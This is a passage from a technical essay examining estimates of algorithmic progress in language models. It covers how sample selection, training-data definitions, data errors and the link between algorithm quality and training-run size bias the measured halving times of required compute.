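| G | 2 | No | 10^23 | 30 | 40 |
| H | 2 | No | 10^22 | 15 | 35 |

The adjusted score measures the quality of the algorithms, and a rise of 10 points means a tenfold saving in compute. From the first year to the second, the average for all models rises from 37 to 42, a saving of 3.2×. The average for the notable models rises from 40 to 46.5, a saving of 4.5×. Comparing the model with the best score in each year, A and then E, gives a saving of 2.0×. The least compute needed to reach 50 points falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, a saving of 10×.

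The last figure also depends on the chosen score. At 40 points there is no compute saving, because the lowest-compute models at that score, B and F, both used 10^24 FLOP.

### How Ho and colleagues chose their models

Ho and colleagues came closest to including all published models. They collected about 410 models from 226 papers, and 370 of them had all the information that the equation needs. The analysis includes only 231, and Ho and colleagues don't fully explain why they excluded the other 139.

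When a paper described several models, the dataset included those that used a different benchmark, differed drastically in size or used significantly different algorithms. Including several sizes from one paper helps to estimate the scaling exponents, because the models are otherwise similar. When a paper had ten or more models, some were left out, and models with the lowest perplexity in each category were preferred.

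This preference makes algorithms look better than average, and if papers with many models became more common over time, it also makes measured progress look faster than it was. Suppose the losses of the variants in a paper have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The best of ten would then be about 0.077 nats below the average, which is equivalent to 3.2× more compute at a loss of 3 and a scaling exponent of 1/45. If every late model had this advantage and no early model did, the measured halving time of 6.6 months should be corrected to 7.4 months. The real effect is probably smaller, since the preference applies only to papers with many models.

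Ho and colleagues also excluded five kinds of models:

| Excluded technique | How it works | What the usual compute figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The model looks up passages in a stored collection while predicting | The stored text and the lookups |
| Cache | The model gives more probability to words that appeared recently | The memory of recent text |
| Compression or pruning | Developers shrink a model after training it | Training the original model |
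| Architecture search | Software tries many network designs and keeps the best | The unsuccessful trials |
| Distillation | The model learns from the outputs of another model | Training the other model |

They expected these models to scale differently, in particular to need a different balance of parameters and data. The exclusions also keep out models whose recorded compute is too low. But these techniques are innovations, so leaving them out removes some real progress. The net effect depends on when each technique was popular, since removing strong early models makes the estimated trend faster and removing strong late ones makes it slower.

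Researchers can also restrict the sample by architecture. The dataset has 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. Because the transformer accounts for so much of the gain, Ho and colleagues fitted the other models separately. The 90% interval for the halving time was −11.7 to 8.0 months, where negative values mean the compute required went up.

In the preprint, Ho and colleagues had a central estimate of 8.8 months for this subset, close to the 8.4 months for the full dataset, but the 95% interval was −30.6 to 34.8 months. A halving time near zero means extremely fast progress, not a lack of progress, which would give a very long halving time, either positive or negative. The interval therefore covers both rapid improvement and rapid decline, and doesn't help determine whether progress depended on the transformer.

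### Matching a reference model

The direct comparisons from the first section use a much narrower sample, namely later models that perform about as well as a chosen reference. The preprint and the published version used different references:

| Reference model | Version of the paper | Halving time (months) | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Published | 11.7 | 2.0× |
| ALiBi | Published | 16.6 | 1.7× |
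| Megatron-LM | Preprint | 14.9 | 1.7× |
| GPT-2 | Preprint | 5.9 | 4.1× |
| Gopher (a 2021 model from DeepMind) | Preprint | 6.9 | 3.3× |

In the preprint, Ho and colleagues noted that the choice of reference could change the rate by a factor of 2.5. The published version drops GPT-2 and Gopher, the references with the shortest halving times. The preprint's direct comparisons gave halving times both shorter and longer than the main estimate of 8 months, but someone who reads only the published version could conclude that direct comparisons consistently show slower progress.

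The matching is also loose. A model counts as matching Megatron-LM if its loss is between 2.87 and 3.06 nats (a perplexity between 17.6 and 21.3). With a scaling exponent of 1/45, moving from the worst loss in this band to the best would take about 18× more compute. The published chart for Megatron-LM labels only seven models, so the halving time could change considerably if the later ones were near one end of the band. An analyst could correct each model's compute for its distance from the reference loss, but that requires a scaling exponent, one of the uncertain quantities a direct comparison is meant to avoid.

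### The "secret sauce" study

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a broad sample of 809 newer models, from October 2022 to March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most come from a leaderboard of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use to answer questions.

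Many of the models on the leaderboard are not independent, because users often fine-tune a popular base model and upload the result as a new one. The team found the training data size for 211 base models, which account for 770 entries. A sample of all published models therefore gives popular base models extra weight.

The team fitted this equation, in which y is the score after a correction for guessing:

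ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β · log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period effect represents progress shared by all developers, and the developer effect represents a company's "secret sauce", the techniques or data that make it more efficient than others. The model effect is whatever remains.

Tenfold more compute raises the log-odds by β = 0.789. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692 higher than for October 2022 to September 2023, so the shared gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, which gives an average of 3.5× per year. This yearly rate is only rough because the period between them already has an effect of 0.702, which means the whole gain came early.

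The differences between developers are larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, compared with small developers, Microsoft uses compute 60.5× as efficiently and DeepSeek 2.3× as efficiently. The paper's "up to 61×" refers to these differences. Efficiency also differs by 41× between individual models at the 10th and 90th percentiles, after accounting for developer and date.

The shared gain depends heavily on the sample. The published coefficients give the following results:

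| Sample | Models | β | Period effect | Shared gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× | 3.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× | 11× |

The gains of 2.2× and 1.7× are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. The 51× gain comes largely from the low β. With a β of 0.885, the same period effect would give only 8×. Splitting the models by compute leaves a narrower range of compute from which to estimate β. The compute figures for many large proprietary models are also third-party estimates, and errors in them would tend to lower β further.

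### Why the frontier and the cheapest models give different answers

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which they define by the best scores. The best model was Llama 2 70B in their first period (30.2%) and GPT-4.5 in their last (84.6%). Between the two, training compute grew by almost 5,000× and the log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the developer +0.3 and the model effect −1.3. The last three terms, which measure efficiency, sum to slightly less than zero, so a rate based on these two models alone would show algorithms getting worse.

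GPT-4.5's compute is one of the outside estimates. When the team removed the models with such estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the best model of the last period. Compute was still the largest contributor, at +1.5. However, the published contributions add up to 1.2, while the two scores imply a rise of 1.8.

Below the frontier, the team found that the compute needed to score 15% fell by about 50× among major developers and by nearly 8,000× when small developers were included. The 50× figure comes from comparing Google's Flan UL2, which used about 10^23.1 FLOP, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used 10^21.4.

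But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a model with 15 billion parameters and then retraining it with distillation. The larger model was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. With that run included, Minitron 4B needed more compute than Flan UL2. Ho and colleagues would have excluded Minitron 4B under two of their rules. The 50× is a reasonable measure of the compute needed to produce a small model when a larger one already exists, but not of the compute needed to reach 15% from scratch.

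The selection rules themselves also explain part of the contrast. Choosing the highest score favors models with enormous compute, while choosing the least compute favors models that are unusually efficient or whose compute is underestimated. The least compute required would also fall as more developers released models, even if the average model did not improve. If the 41× spread between models follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most efficient of 100 similar models would be expected to need about 4× less compute than the most efficient of 10.

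### Estimates of catch-up progress

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) measured catch-up directly. Scher took capability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index averages ten benchmarks, and compute estimates mostly from Epoch AI. For each score threshold (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date to estimate how fast the required compute fell each year.

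The savings ranged from 2× per year at a score of 50 to 30,000× per year at a score of 45. A weighted average of the logarithms gives 57× per year, which is rounded to 60× in the title. The median is 16× per year. The average corresponds to a halving time of about 2 months, and the median to about 3 months.

The median is the better summary, because the average depends heavily on the extreme result for a score of 45. That series covers less than seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, and algorithms clearly did not improve tenfold in a week. Leaving out the score of 45 and keeping the other weights lowers the average from 57× to 25×.

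In the comments, a reader argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were largely responsible for the result. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×. The reader accepted this but still considered the estimates too high, because later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and to use long reasoning. Their forecasts were still close. Scher expected that by September 2026, matching the year-old DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would take 20× less compute, and the reader expected about 13× less.

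One of Scher's examples shows why long reasoning matters. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with 11× less training compute. But it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, and Scher estimates that running the index cost $38 for the newer model, about 11× the $3.40 for the older one.

Scher also disagrees with *Rosetta Stone* for leaving distilled models out of its main estimate. Scher argues that they belong in a measure of catch-up because a developer who is catching up can normally learn from existing models. This is right for catch-up but not for the frontier, where no better model exists to learn from. *Rosetta Stone*'s direct comparison of matched models gave savings of 2× to 400× per year, with a median of about 10×. Scher's personal estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×, so even the evidence for fast catch-up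 does not rule out a rate below the 2.8× estimated by Ho and colleagues.

### Prices and the choice of sample

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studies the price of running a model to get a given benchmark score. This differs from training compute, because a developer can use more compute to train a small model that is cheaper to run. The paper is still useful here because it reports results for two samples, which shows the effect of the selection rule unusually clearly. The restricted sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

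| Benchmark | Models | Yearly price reduction, restricted sample | Yearly price reduction, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | All | 5.3× | 3.8× |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 4.6× | 1.2× |
| AIME (math) | All | 11.7× | 7.0× |
| AIME | Open-weight | 4.7× | 2.7× |

The restricted sample shows faster progress in every row. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the excluded models may serve different goals, such as speed. The rule itself also biases the results toward falling prices, because it excludes new models that cost more without scoring higher.

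To isolate algorithmic progress, the team used open-weight models, whose prices should contain little profit, and divided the fall in their prices by the fall in hardware prices. On GPQA Diamond, this gives an efficiency gain of 3.2× per year in the restricted sample. With all open-weight models it gives 0.85×, which would mean that algorithms became slightly less efficient, although the 90% interval of 0.43× to 1.70× also allows for modest progress. Before the hardware adjustment, the fall in prices also varied with the GPQA Diamond score, at 31× per year for the highest range of scores and 1.7× for the lowest.

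These differences weaken an apparent agreement between sources. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three estimates give nearly the same halving time: 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 months from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7.5 months from Gundlach and colleagues. But Epoch AI's estimate is for training published models, Amodei's is a guess, and Gundlach and colleagues' is for the price of running the most cost-effective open-weight models. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate would not agree with the others if they had used all open-weight models.

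The choice of models can also change a forecast. Tadepalli gives the 3.2× figure half the weight in an estimate of efficiency progress. Dividing the resulting rate by the growth in research staff gives 1.07, just above the 1 required for self-sustaining acceleration. Replacing 3.2× with 0.85× would lower the result to 0.29. The restricted sample suits this forecast better because a company automating its research would use the cheapest model that could do the work.

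## Recording model size and training data, and correcting errors

Besides a score, Ho and colleagues' equation requires each model's publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, and papers often leave one of these out. Epoch AI's database of 3,731 models includes the parameter count for 64% of them, training compute for 38%, and the number of passes through the training data for only 22%.

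### Dates and parameter counts

Errors in dates matter least. When Epoch AI knows only the year of publication, it enters July 1, so the date can be wrong by up to six months. If perplexity falls by 10% per year, six months amounts to about 0.05 nats, which is small compared with the preferred equation's typical error of 0.22. A constant delay between training and publication also does no harm, because it shifts every date equally.

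Ho and colleagues used the parameter count given in each paper if there was one. If a paper built on a well-known model without giving a size, they used the earlier model's size. This overstates the algorithmic improvement if the newer model had more parameters. For some recurrent networks, they calculated the size from the architecture.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to filling in missing values, gives formulas for counting a network's parameters. In a network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and two LSTM layers of 1,500 units, the embedding table, which turns words into vectors, has 10,000 × 1,500 = 15 million parameters. Each LSTM layer has 4 × (1,500 + 1,500) × 1,500 = 18 million, and the output layer has another 15 million. The total is 66 million, the same as for the 2014 LSTM tested on Penn Treebank.

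A network with the same two layers and the WikiText-103 vocabulary of 267,735 words would have about 840 million parameters, unless its developers shared or compressed the word tables. Looking up a word takes almost no arithmetic, so 6ND would overstate this network's training compute by a factor of 1.9.

Whether to count embeddings is an important choice, and papers often don't report it. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that 15 do not explain how they counted parameters or FLOP. Differences in counting are also a major reason why two influential scaling laws, from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about how much data a model needs.

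### Models with undisclosed inputs

The fit can't include a model with a benchmark score unless its size and training data are known. The missing models are not a random sample, because the companies with the strongest models often keep these details secret. Denain (2025) notes in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that its trends leave out many top-performing models, such as OpenAI's o1, for this reason. If secretive companies have better algorithms than open ones, and the gap has grown, leaving out their models makes progress look slower than it is.

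The alternative is to estimate the missing value. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Llama 2 70B in two ways. Multiplying 6 by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying the reported chip hours by the chips' speed and an assumed utilization of 40% gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates agree to within 9%, but few models are this well documented. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% intervals of 3×, 10× and 31× in either direction. It labels its estimate for GPT-4 "speculative". If algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given performance by 2.8× per year, a 10× error in compute is as large as about two years of progress.

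Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using the compute that other models needed to reach the same scores. It warns that analyses of benchmarks and compute should exclude these estimates. The method assumes that the model's algorithms are about as good as those of the comparison models, so the data won't show any algorithmic advantage the model has.

### What counts as training data

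The amount of training data can be defined in several ways. Our World in Data (2025) uses dataset size, which counts each example once even if the model trains on it several times. Ho and colleagues also use dataset size for their main estimate, adding fine-tuning data to pretraining data.

Their second definition is tokens seen, which is dataset size multiplied by the number of passes. When a paper did not give the number of passes, they tried to calculate it from the training settings. For example, training for 100,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens gives 6.6 billion tokens seen, or about 63 passes over WikiText-103.

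The third definition also counts repeated tokens, but gives them less weight each time. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how the value of data falls with repetition. They fitted this formula for the equivalent amount of fresh data:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique data, nearly the 4 times they would be worth if all the text were new. The total never exceeds 16 times the unique data, regardless of the number of passes.

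For a model that reads a huge collection once, all three definitions give the same number. For small benchmarks they differ enormously, because some papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes:

| Training run | Dataset size | Tokens seen | With diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 500 passes | 0.93 million | 465 million | 15 million |
| WikiText-103, 16 passes | 103 million | 1.65 billion | 1.08 billion |
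| Web text, 1 pass | 300 billion | 300 billion | 300 billion |

The web model has about 320,000 times as much data as the Penn Treebank model by dataset size, but only 650 times as much by tokens seen. The choice of definition therefore affects how much of the improvement between the two models the equation attributes to data rather than algorithms. The two ratios differ by a factor of about 500, which is equivalent to nearly five years of algorithmic progress at the fitted rate for data efficiency.

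Training compute depends on tokens seen, so using dataset size for D also makes 6ND too low by a factor equal to the number of passes over the data. The published halving time therefore describes how fast parameters multiplied by unique tokens fell. This matches the fall in compute only if the typical number of passes did not change over time.

### How the definition changes the halving time

Ho and colleagues refitted their equation with each definition. They either left out models with an unknown number of passes, which removed about 100 models, or assumed a single pass for them. The table gives median halving times in months, with 95% intervals in brackets, for the published version and the March 2024 preprint.

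| Definition | Unknown passes | Published | Preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Not needed | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) |
| Tokens seen | Model left out | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) |
| Tokens seen | Set to one | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) |
| Diminishing returns | Model left out | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) |
| Diminishing returns | Set to one | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) |

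All the published intervals include 6.1 months, but the medians are far apart. They correspond to savings between 3.9× and about 130× per year.

Part of the fall from 6.1 to 3.0 months probably comes from the change of sample. Among the models with a known number of passes over the training data, the median is similar whether the fit uses tokens seen (3.0 months) or diminishing returns (3.4 months). Under diminishing returns, adding the other 100 models raises the median from 3.4 to 5.8 months. A fit using dataset size on the smaller sample would separate the effect of the definition from that of the sample, but this test is missing.

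Assuming one pass over the training data when the number is unknown is a poor choice for small benchmarks. If a Penn Treebank model really made 500 passes, the estimate of tokens seen is 500 times too low. When the calculation allows for diminishing returns from repeated passes, the error is at most a factor of 16, which may explain why that version gives a more plausible result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be bad for tokens seen. It would be better to use the typical number of passes for the same benchmark and period, and to repeat the fit over a plausible range.

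The interval from −7.3 to 20.2 months includes both very fast improvement and very fast decline, as does the interval for non-transformers. An interval for the yearly rate would be clearer, since a rate of zero means no progress.

Ho and colleagues kept dataset size as their measure of training data for simplicity, but they think a definition with diminishing returns for repeated data is also feasible. That definition is better in principle, since repeated data clearly has some value but less than fresh data. However, it is hard to choose how much to discount the repeated data. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted their discount to web text with at least 100 million unique tokens, over 100 times as many as Penn Treebank has. Their formula also doesn't account for runs in which too many passes over the data make the model worse.

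Newer work suggests that the discount for repeated data should depend on dataset size. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyzes linear regression, a much simpler setting, and finds that the maximum benefit of repetition can grow with the logarithm of dataset size. If this carried over to language models, the maximum of 16 for 100 million tokens would be about 12 for Penn Treebank.

The value of repeated data also depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. In experiments from October 2026, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that the second pass is worth 87–102% as much as fresh data. With eight passes, a repeated token is worth about 65% as much as a fresh one at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5. Even 500 passes through Penn Treebank would give the 66-million-parameter LSTM only 7 tokens per parameter. This suggests that most of those passes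 were worthless, though the heavy regularization in such networks probably made repetition more useful than in these experiments.

### Several models from one paper

Models from the same paper usually share code, training data and a test procedure. If the procedure lowers perplexity by 10%, it does so for all of them, so a fit that treats them as independent will give confidence intervals that are too narrow. Ho and colleagues' dataset originally had 14 models from the paper on OPT, a family of models from Meta.

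With a correlation of ρ between their errors, n models tell an analyst as much about an average as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At the estimated correlation of about 0.45, the 14 OPT models count as 2.0 independent models and three of them count as 1.6. The usual limit of three models per paper therefore loses little information about the average level of loss. (The main text says this limit removed about 50 models, while an appendix says about 35.)

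But limiting each paper to three models discards useful information about scaling. When models from one paper differ mainly in size, comparing them cancels out their shared errors, which helps determine the scaling exponents. Ho and colleagues therefore also kept every model and estimated the correlation as part of the fit. This gave a median halving time of 4.5 months (90% interval 1.5 to 9.9), compared with 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) under the limit.

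The intervals overlap heavily, so the two methods give compatible estimates. However, the upper end of the correlation interval is 6.6 times the lower end, compared with 3.4 times for the main estimate, so the main estimate may be less precise than it looks.

### The second review of the data

Between the preprint and the published version, Ho and colleagues checked their data again and corrected the errors they found. They don't say how many errors there were or which fields were affected. Most of the medians became shorter:

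| Estimate | Preprint median (months) | Published median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Pooled specifications | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| With a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| With an irreducible loss | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| All models, with correlation | 8.1 | 4.5 |

For the preferred equation, the 95% interval widened from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.6–14.8 (a footnote gives the new lower end as 2.4). Ho and colleagues point out that the new median, 6.1 months, is well within the old interval. But the change is large when extrapolated. Over nine years, halving every 8.4 months, the old median, reduces the compute needed by about 7,400×, compared with 210,000× at the new median.

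Nearly all of this change comes from the data exponent β, which fell from 0.040 in the preprint to 0.030. Putting only the new β into the old estimates shortens the halving time from 8.7 to 6.6 months, which matches the new estimates. Random mistakes in dataset sizes normally make β too small, so correcting them should have raised it. Since β fell, the mistakes may have been systematic or concentrated in a few influential models.

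The pooled estimate moved less, from 7.8 to 7.5 months, but its interval became much wider. The preprint's 95% interval was 1.5 to 17.6 months. The published version's 95% interval appears to be 0.9 to 24.6 months, and its 90% interval is 1.7 to 22.5 months. Part of the widening comes from a new pooling method. The preprint pooled the ten combinations of specification and penalty strength that predicted best, so one specification could appear several times. The published version uses each specification once, with its best penalty, which better represents the disagreement between specifications. Because the data and the method changed together, we don't know how much each affected the pooled result.

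The headline estimate of about 8 months and the estimated 22,000× saving did not change after these changes were made. However, the preprint's halving time of 7.8 months would give a saving of only about 15,000× over nine years.

### A checklist for an auditor

Ho and colleagues published their data and code, so others can repeat these checks. That is unusual in related work: Li and colleagues found analysis code for only 19 of their 51 papers. Someone auditing such a dataset should:

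- Compare a random sample of entries with the original papers, and report the error rate for each field.
- Mark every value as reported, calculated or assumed, and refit without the assumed ones.
- Record unique tokens and passes separately, then test each definition of training data on the same set of models.
- Check whether parameter counts include embeddings.
- Remove any compute figures inferred from benchmark scores.
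- Compare the dates and scores of excluded models with those of included ones.
- Account for correlation within papers, and resample whole papers when calculating intervals.
- Change the data and the method one at a time, and label every interval as 90% or 95%.

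## When algorithm quality and the size of training runs are related

A dataset with no errors can still give a biased estimate of the rate of progress. In Ho and colleagues' equation, algorithm quality depends only on the date, which implies that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this would rule out any difference in algorithm quality between Anthropic, xAI and university researchers in the same year.

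Differences in algorithm quality may influence the size of training runs, because developers can test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much compute to use. A regression can then attribute gains from better algorithms to compute, or the reverse. If quality and size were unrelated, these differences would just add noise.

Suppose two models come out on the same day, one trained on ten times as much data as the other. If the algorithms are equally good and the data exponent β is 0.10, the larger dataset lowers the loss by 21%. If the developer with more data also has algorithms that make each token as useful as two, the loss is 26% lower. An analyst who can't see the algorithms will conclude that β is 0.13. If the algorithms instead make each token only half as useful, the loss is 15% lower and β appears to be 0.07.

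### The bias in a simplified equation

To work out the effect on the rate of progress, Whitfill leaves out the irreducible loss and assumes that models have so many parameters that only data limits them. This leaves

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·t − β·ε

Here ε is the hidden algorithm quality, the logarithm of the factor by which a model's algorithms make its data more effective than the average for its date. By definition, ε has no trend over time. The dataset doesn't record ε, so the analyst has to fit the equation without the last term.

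Let g be the yearly growth of ln D, and let s be the amount by which ε rises, at a given date, when ln D rises by one. (Whitfill works with covariances. In those terms, s is the covariance of ln D and ε divided by the variance of ln D around its trend.) Then ε equals s·(ln D − g·t) plus a part unrelated to data or date, and the equation becomes

ln L = constant − β(1 + s)·ln D − (β_year − β·s·g)·t + noise

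The fit therefore finds β(1 + s) instead of β, and β_year − β·s·g instead of β_year. If the true rate of progress is r = β_year/β, the estimated rate is

r̂ = (r − s·g)/(1 + s)

When better algorithms go with larger datasets, s is positive and the estimate is too low. When they go with smaller datasets, s is negative and the estimate is too high. This is Whitfill's theorem, and it has four conditions:

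- Datasets grow over time (g > 0).
- More data lowers the loss (β > 0).
- Algorithms improve (β_year > 0).
- The relation between quality and data is not too negative (s > −1). Otherwise, models with more data would tend to have higher losses, and the fitted exponent would be negative or zero.

The same argument applies to parameters.

Adding g to both sides gives r̂ + g = (r + g)/(1 + s). Multiplying by the fitted exponent then shows that the fit gets the total yearly fall in loss right but divides it incorrectly between more data and better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to economists' measure of productivity, which is the growth that inputs don't explain. If the fit attributes too much of the improvement to inputs, it underestimates algorithmic progress by the same amount.

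### Which sign is more likely

Whitfill gives plausible explanations for both a positive and a negative correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because building a good data pipeline takes much of the same expertise as developing good algorithms. The correlation could instead be negative, because a company with much better algorithms may be able to release the leading model with a modest dataset. If it only cares about being ahead, it has no reason to use more data, while a competitor with worse algorithms needs a huge dataset to keep up.

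The evidence from newer models is mixed. Mertens and colleagues found that all ten major developers in their sample use compute more efficiently than small developers do, which suggests a positive relation. But they also found that developers of larger models tend to be less efficient. They estimate that a developer whose models are ten times larger has a compute multiplier 6.6 points lower, though this difference is not statistically significant. They suggest this may be because developers can experiment more often at small scale. A negative relation could also appear if developers publish small models only when they are unusually good.

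Algorithm quality and the size of training runs can be positively related even if every developer knows the same algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9× to 29× as the target loss fell. If an algorithm helps more in larger runs, the models trained with the most compute will appear to have the best algorithms for their date.

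### The simulation

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill generated artificial losses for the publication dates and dataset sizes in Ho and colleagues' data. Whitfill set the true rate of progress at 45% per year, about half of what Ho and colleagues had found for data. Whitfill then drew hidden quality at random, with correlations to ln D ranging from −1 to 1, and fitted the equation without it, running 1,000 simulations for each correlation.

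When the correlation between algorithm quality and training run size was 0.5, a true rate of progress of 45% per year appeared as 16.5%, and when the correlation was −0.5, it appeared as 93%. These are logarithmic rates, so the data needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of 1.6 per year, but appeared to fall by a factor of 1.2 with the positive correlation and 2.5 with the negative one.

The formula above reproduces both results if g is about 0.95 and s is about 0.25 or −0.25. A g of 0.95 means that datasets grew 2.6× per year. An s of 0.25 means that a model trained on ten times as much data as another from the same date has algorithms that make its data 1.8 times as effective. The exponent β, which Whitfill set to 0.37, cancels out of the estimated rate.

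The size of the bias depends mainly on how much hidden quality varies. Whitfill set its standard deviation to half the average progress since the reference date, and warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously. The formula gives the results for other values:

| Standard deviation of hidden quality | Estimate at a correlation of 0.5 | Estimate at a correlation of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of Whitfill's value | 29% | 65% |
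| Whitfill's value | 16.5% | 93% |
| Twice Whitfill's value | −2% | 191% |

Whitfill's value for the standard deviation seems reasonable. It would equal a factor of 3.9 in data if the average model appeared six years after the reference date. The 41× gap that Mertens and colleagues found between efficient and inefficient models implies a standard deviation of about 4.3× in compute, if the differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is much harder to judge because nobody can observe hidden quality directly.

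### Is progress overstated ninefold?

To estimate roughly how large the bias is, Whitfill compares Ho and colleagues' data exponent, β, with the one from controlled experiments. In these, researchers vary the amount of data but keep the algorithms fixed, so hidden quality can't distort the result. The experiments behind the Chinchilla law, and a later reanalysis of them, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' preprint gives 0.040. If the true exponent is about nine times larger than the fitted one, dividing β_year by it gives a rate of progress about nine times lower. With the 0.030 in the published version, the factor would be 12.

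Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. The factor of nine applies to the yearly rate, not the total gain, so it would reduce the 22,000× gain over nine years to about 3×. That is hard to reconcile with the 7.9× gain over LSTMs that researchers measured directly even at a small scale.

The calculation also holds the time coefficient fixed, although Whitfill's own model implies that selection distorts it too. In that model, the true time coefficient is

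β_year = β̂_year − g·(β − β̂)

where β̂ and β̂_year are the fitted values. The preprint has a β̂_year of 0.036. With g at 0.95 and a true β of 0.37, the true β_year would be −0.28. Algorithms would have become so much worse that developers needed about twice as much data each year to reach the same loss. The result is positive only if datasets grew by less than about 12% per year. Selection therefore can't explain the whole gap between the exponents unless algorithms deteriorated.

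Even much less selection would matter. If the true β were 0.06 instead of 0.04, the yearly rate of progress in the use of data would fall from 0.90 to 0.28. At a β of about 0.08, it would be zero. Ho and colleagues give each text its own constants, so the simplified model exaggerates this sensitivity if datasets grew more slowly among models tested on the same text.

### The missing floor on the loss

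The two exponents also come from different equations. The experimental law has a floor, the irreducible loss, and its exponent describes how quickly the loss above that floor shrinks. Ho and colleagues' main equation has no floor, so its exponents describe the total loss, which shrinks more slowly in percentage terms.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a floor of 1.9 nats for its experiments on web text. If the same floor applied here and only data limited the models, an exponent of 0.37 would look much smaller in a fit without a floor:

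| Total loss | Loss above the floor | Apparent exponent without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

A missing loss floor can therefore explain a large part of the gap even without selection. At any given loss, it shrinks the time coefficient in the same proportion as the exponent, so their ratio, which is the rate of progress, stays the same. Correcting only the exponent would make progress look far too slow.

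Ho and colleagues considered the missing floor on the loss as an explanation but gave it little weight, because adding one to their equation barely changed the exponents. The data exponent was 0.028 with a floor and 0.030 without. But their fit put the floor at zero for WikiText-103 and at −0.11 nats for WikiText-2, although a loss can't be negative. A floor of zero leaves the equation unchanged, so we would expect similar exponents.

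They attribute this to the models covering too narrow a range of compute. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Over most of this range, the Chinchilla law and an earlier scaling law from 2020 predict similar slopes, even though their exponents for compute are about 0.3 and 0.048. The two laws diverge strongly only below about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and above 10^22.

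Like the published fit, the 2020 law has no floor. A steep curve with a floor can look like a shallow curve without one over a limited range. The published fit's narrow interval for β, 0.020 to 0.050, is misleading as a test against 0.37 because it assumes there is no floor. The 2020 exponent also came from controlled experiments, and it is much closer to Ho and colleagues' estimates, which imply about 0.05 by their own account and 0.022 by the calculation in the first section. Most of the ninefold gap is therefore probably due to the form of the equation. A remaining gap of about a factor of two could reflect selection, errors in the recorded dataset sizes, or both.

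### Ho's reply

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that the assumption of equal quality across developers is clearly false, and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks that the compute required falls severalfold each year, with a best guess of 10× and an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This guess includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out.

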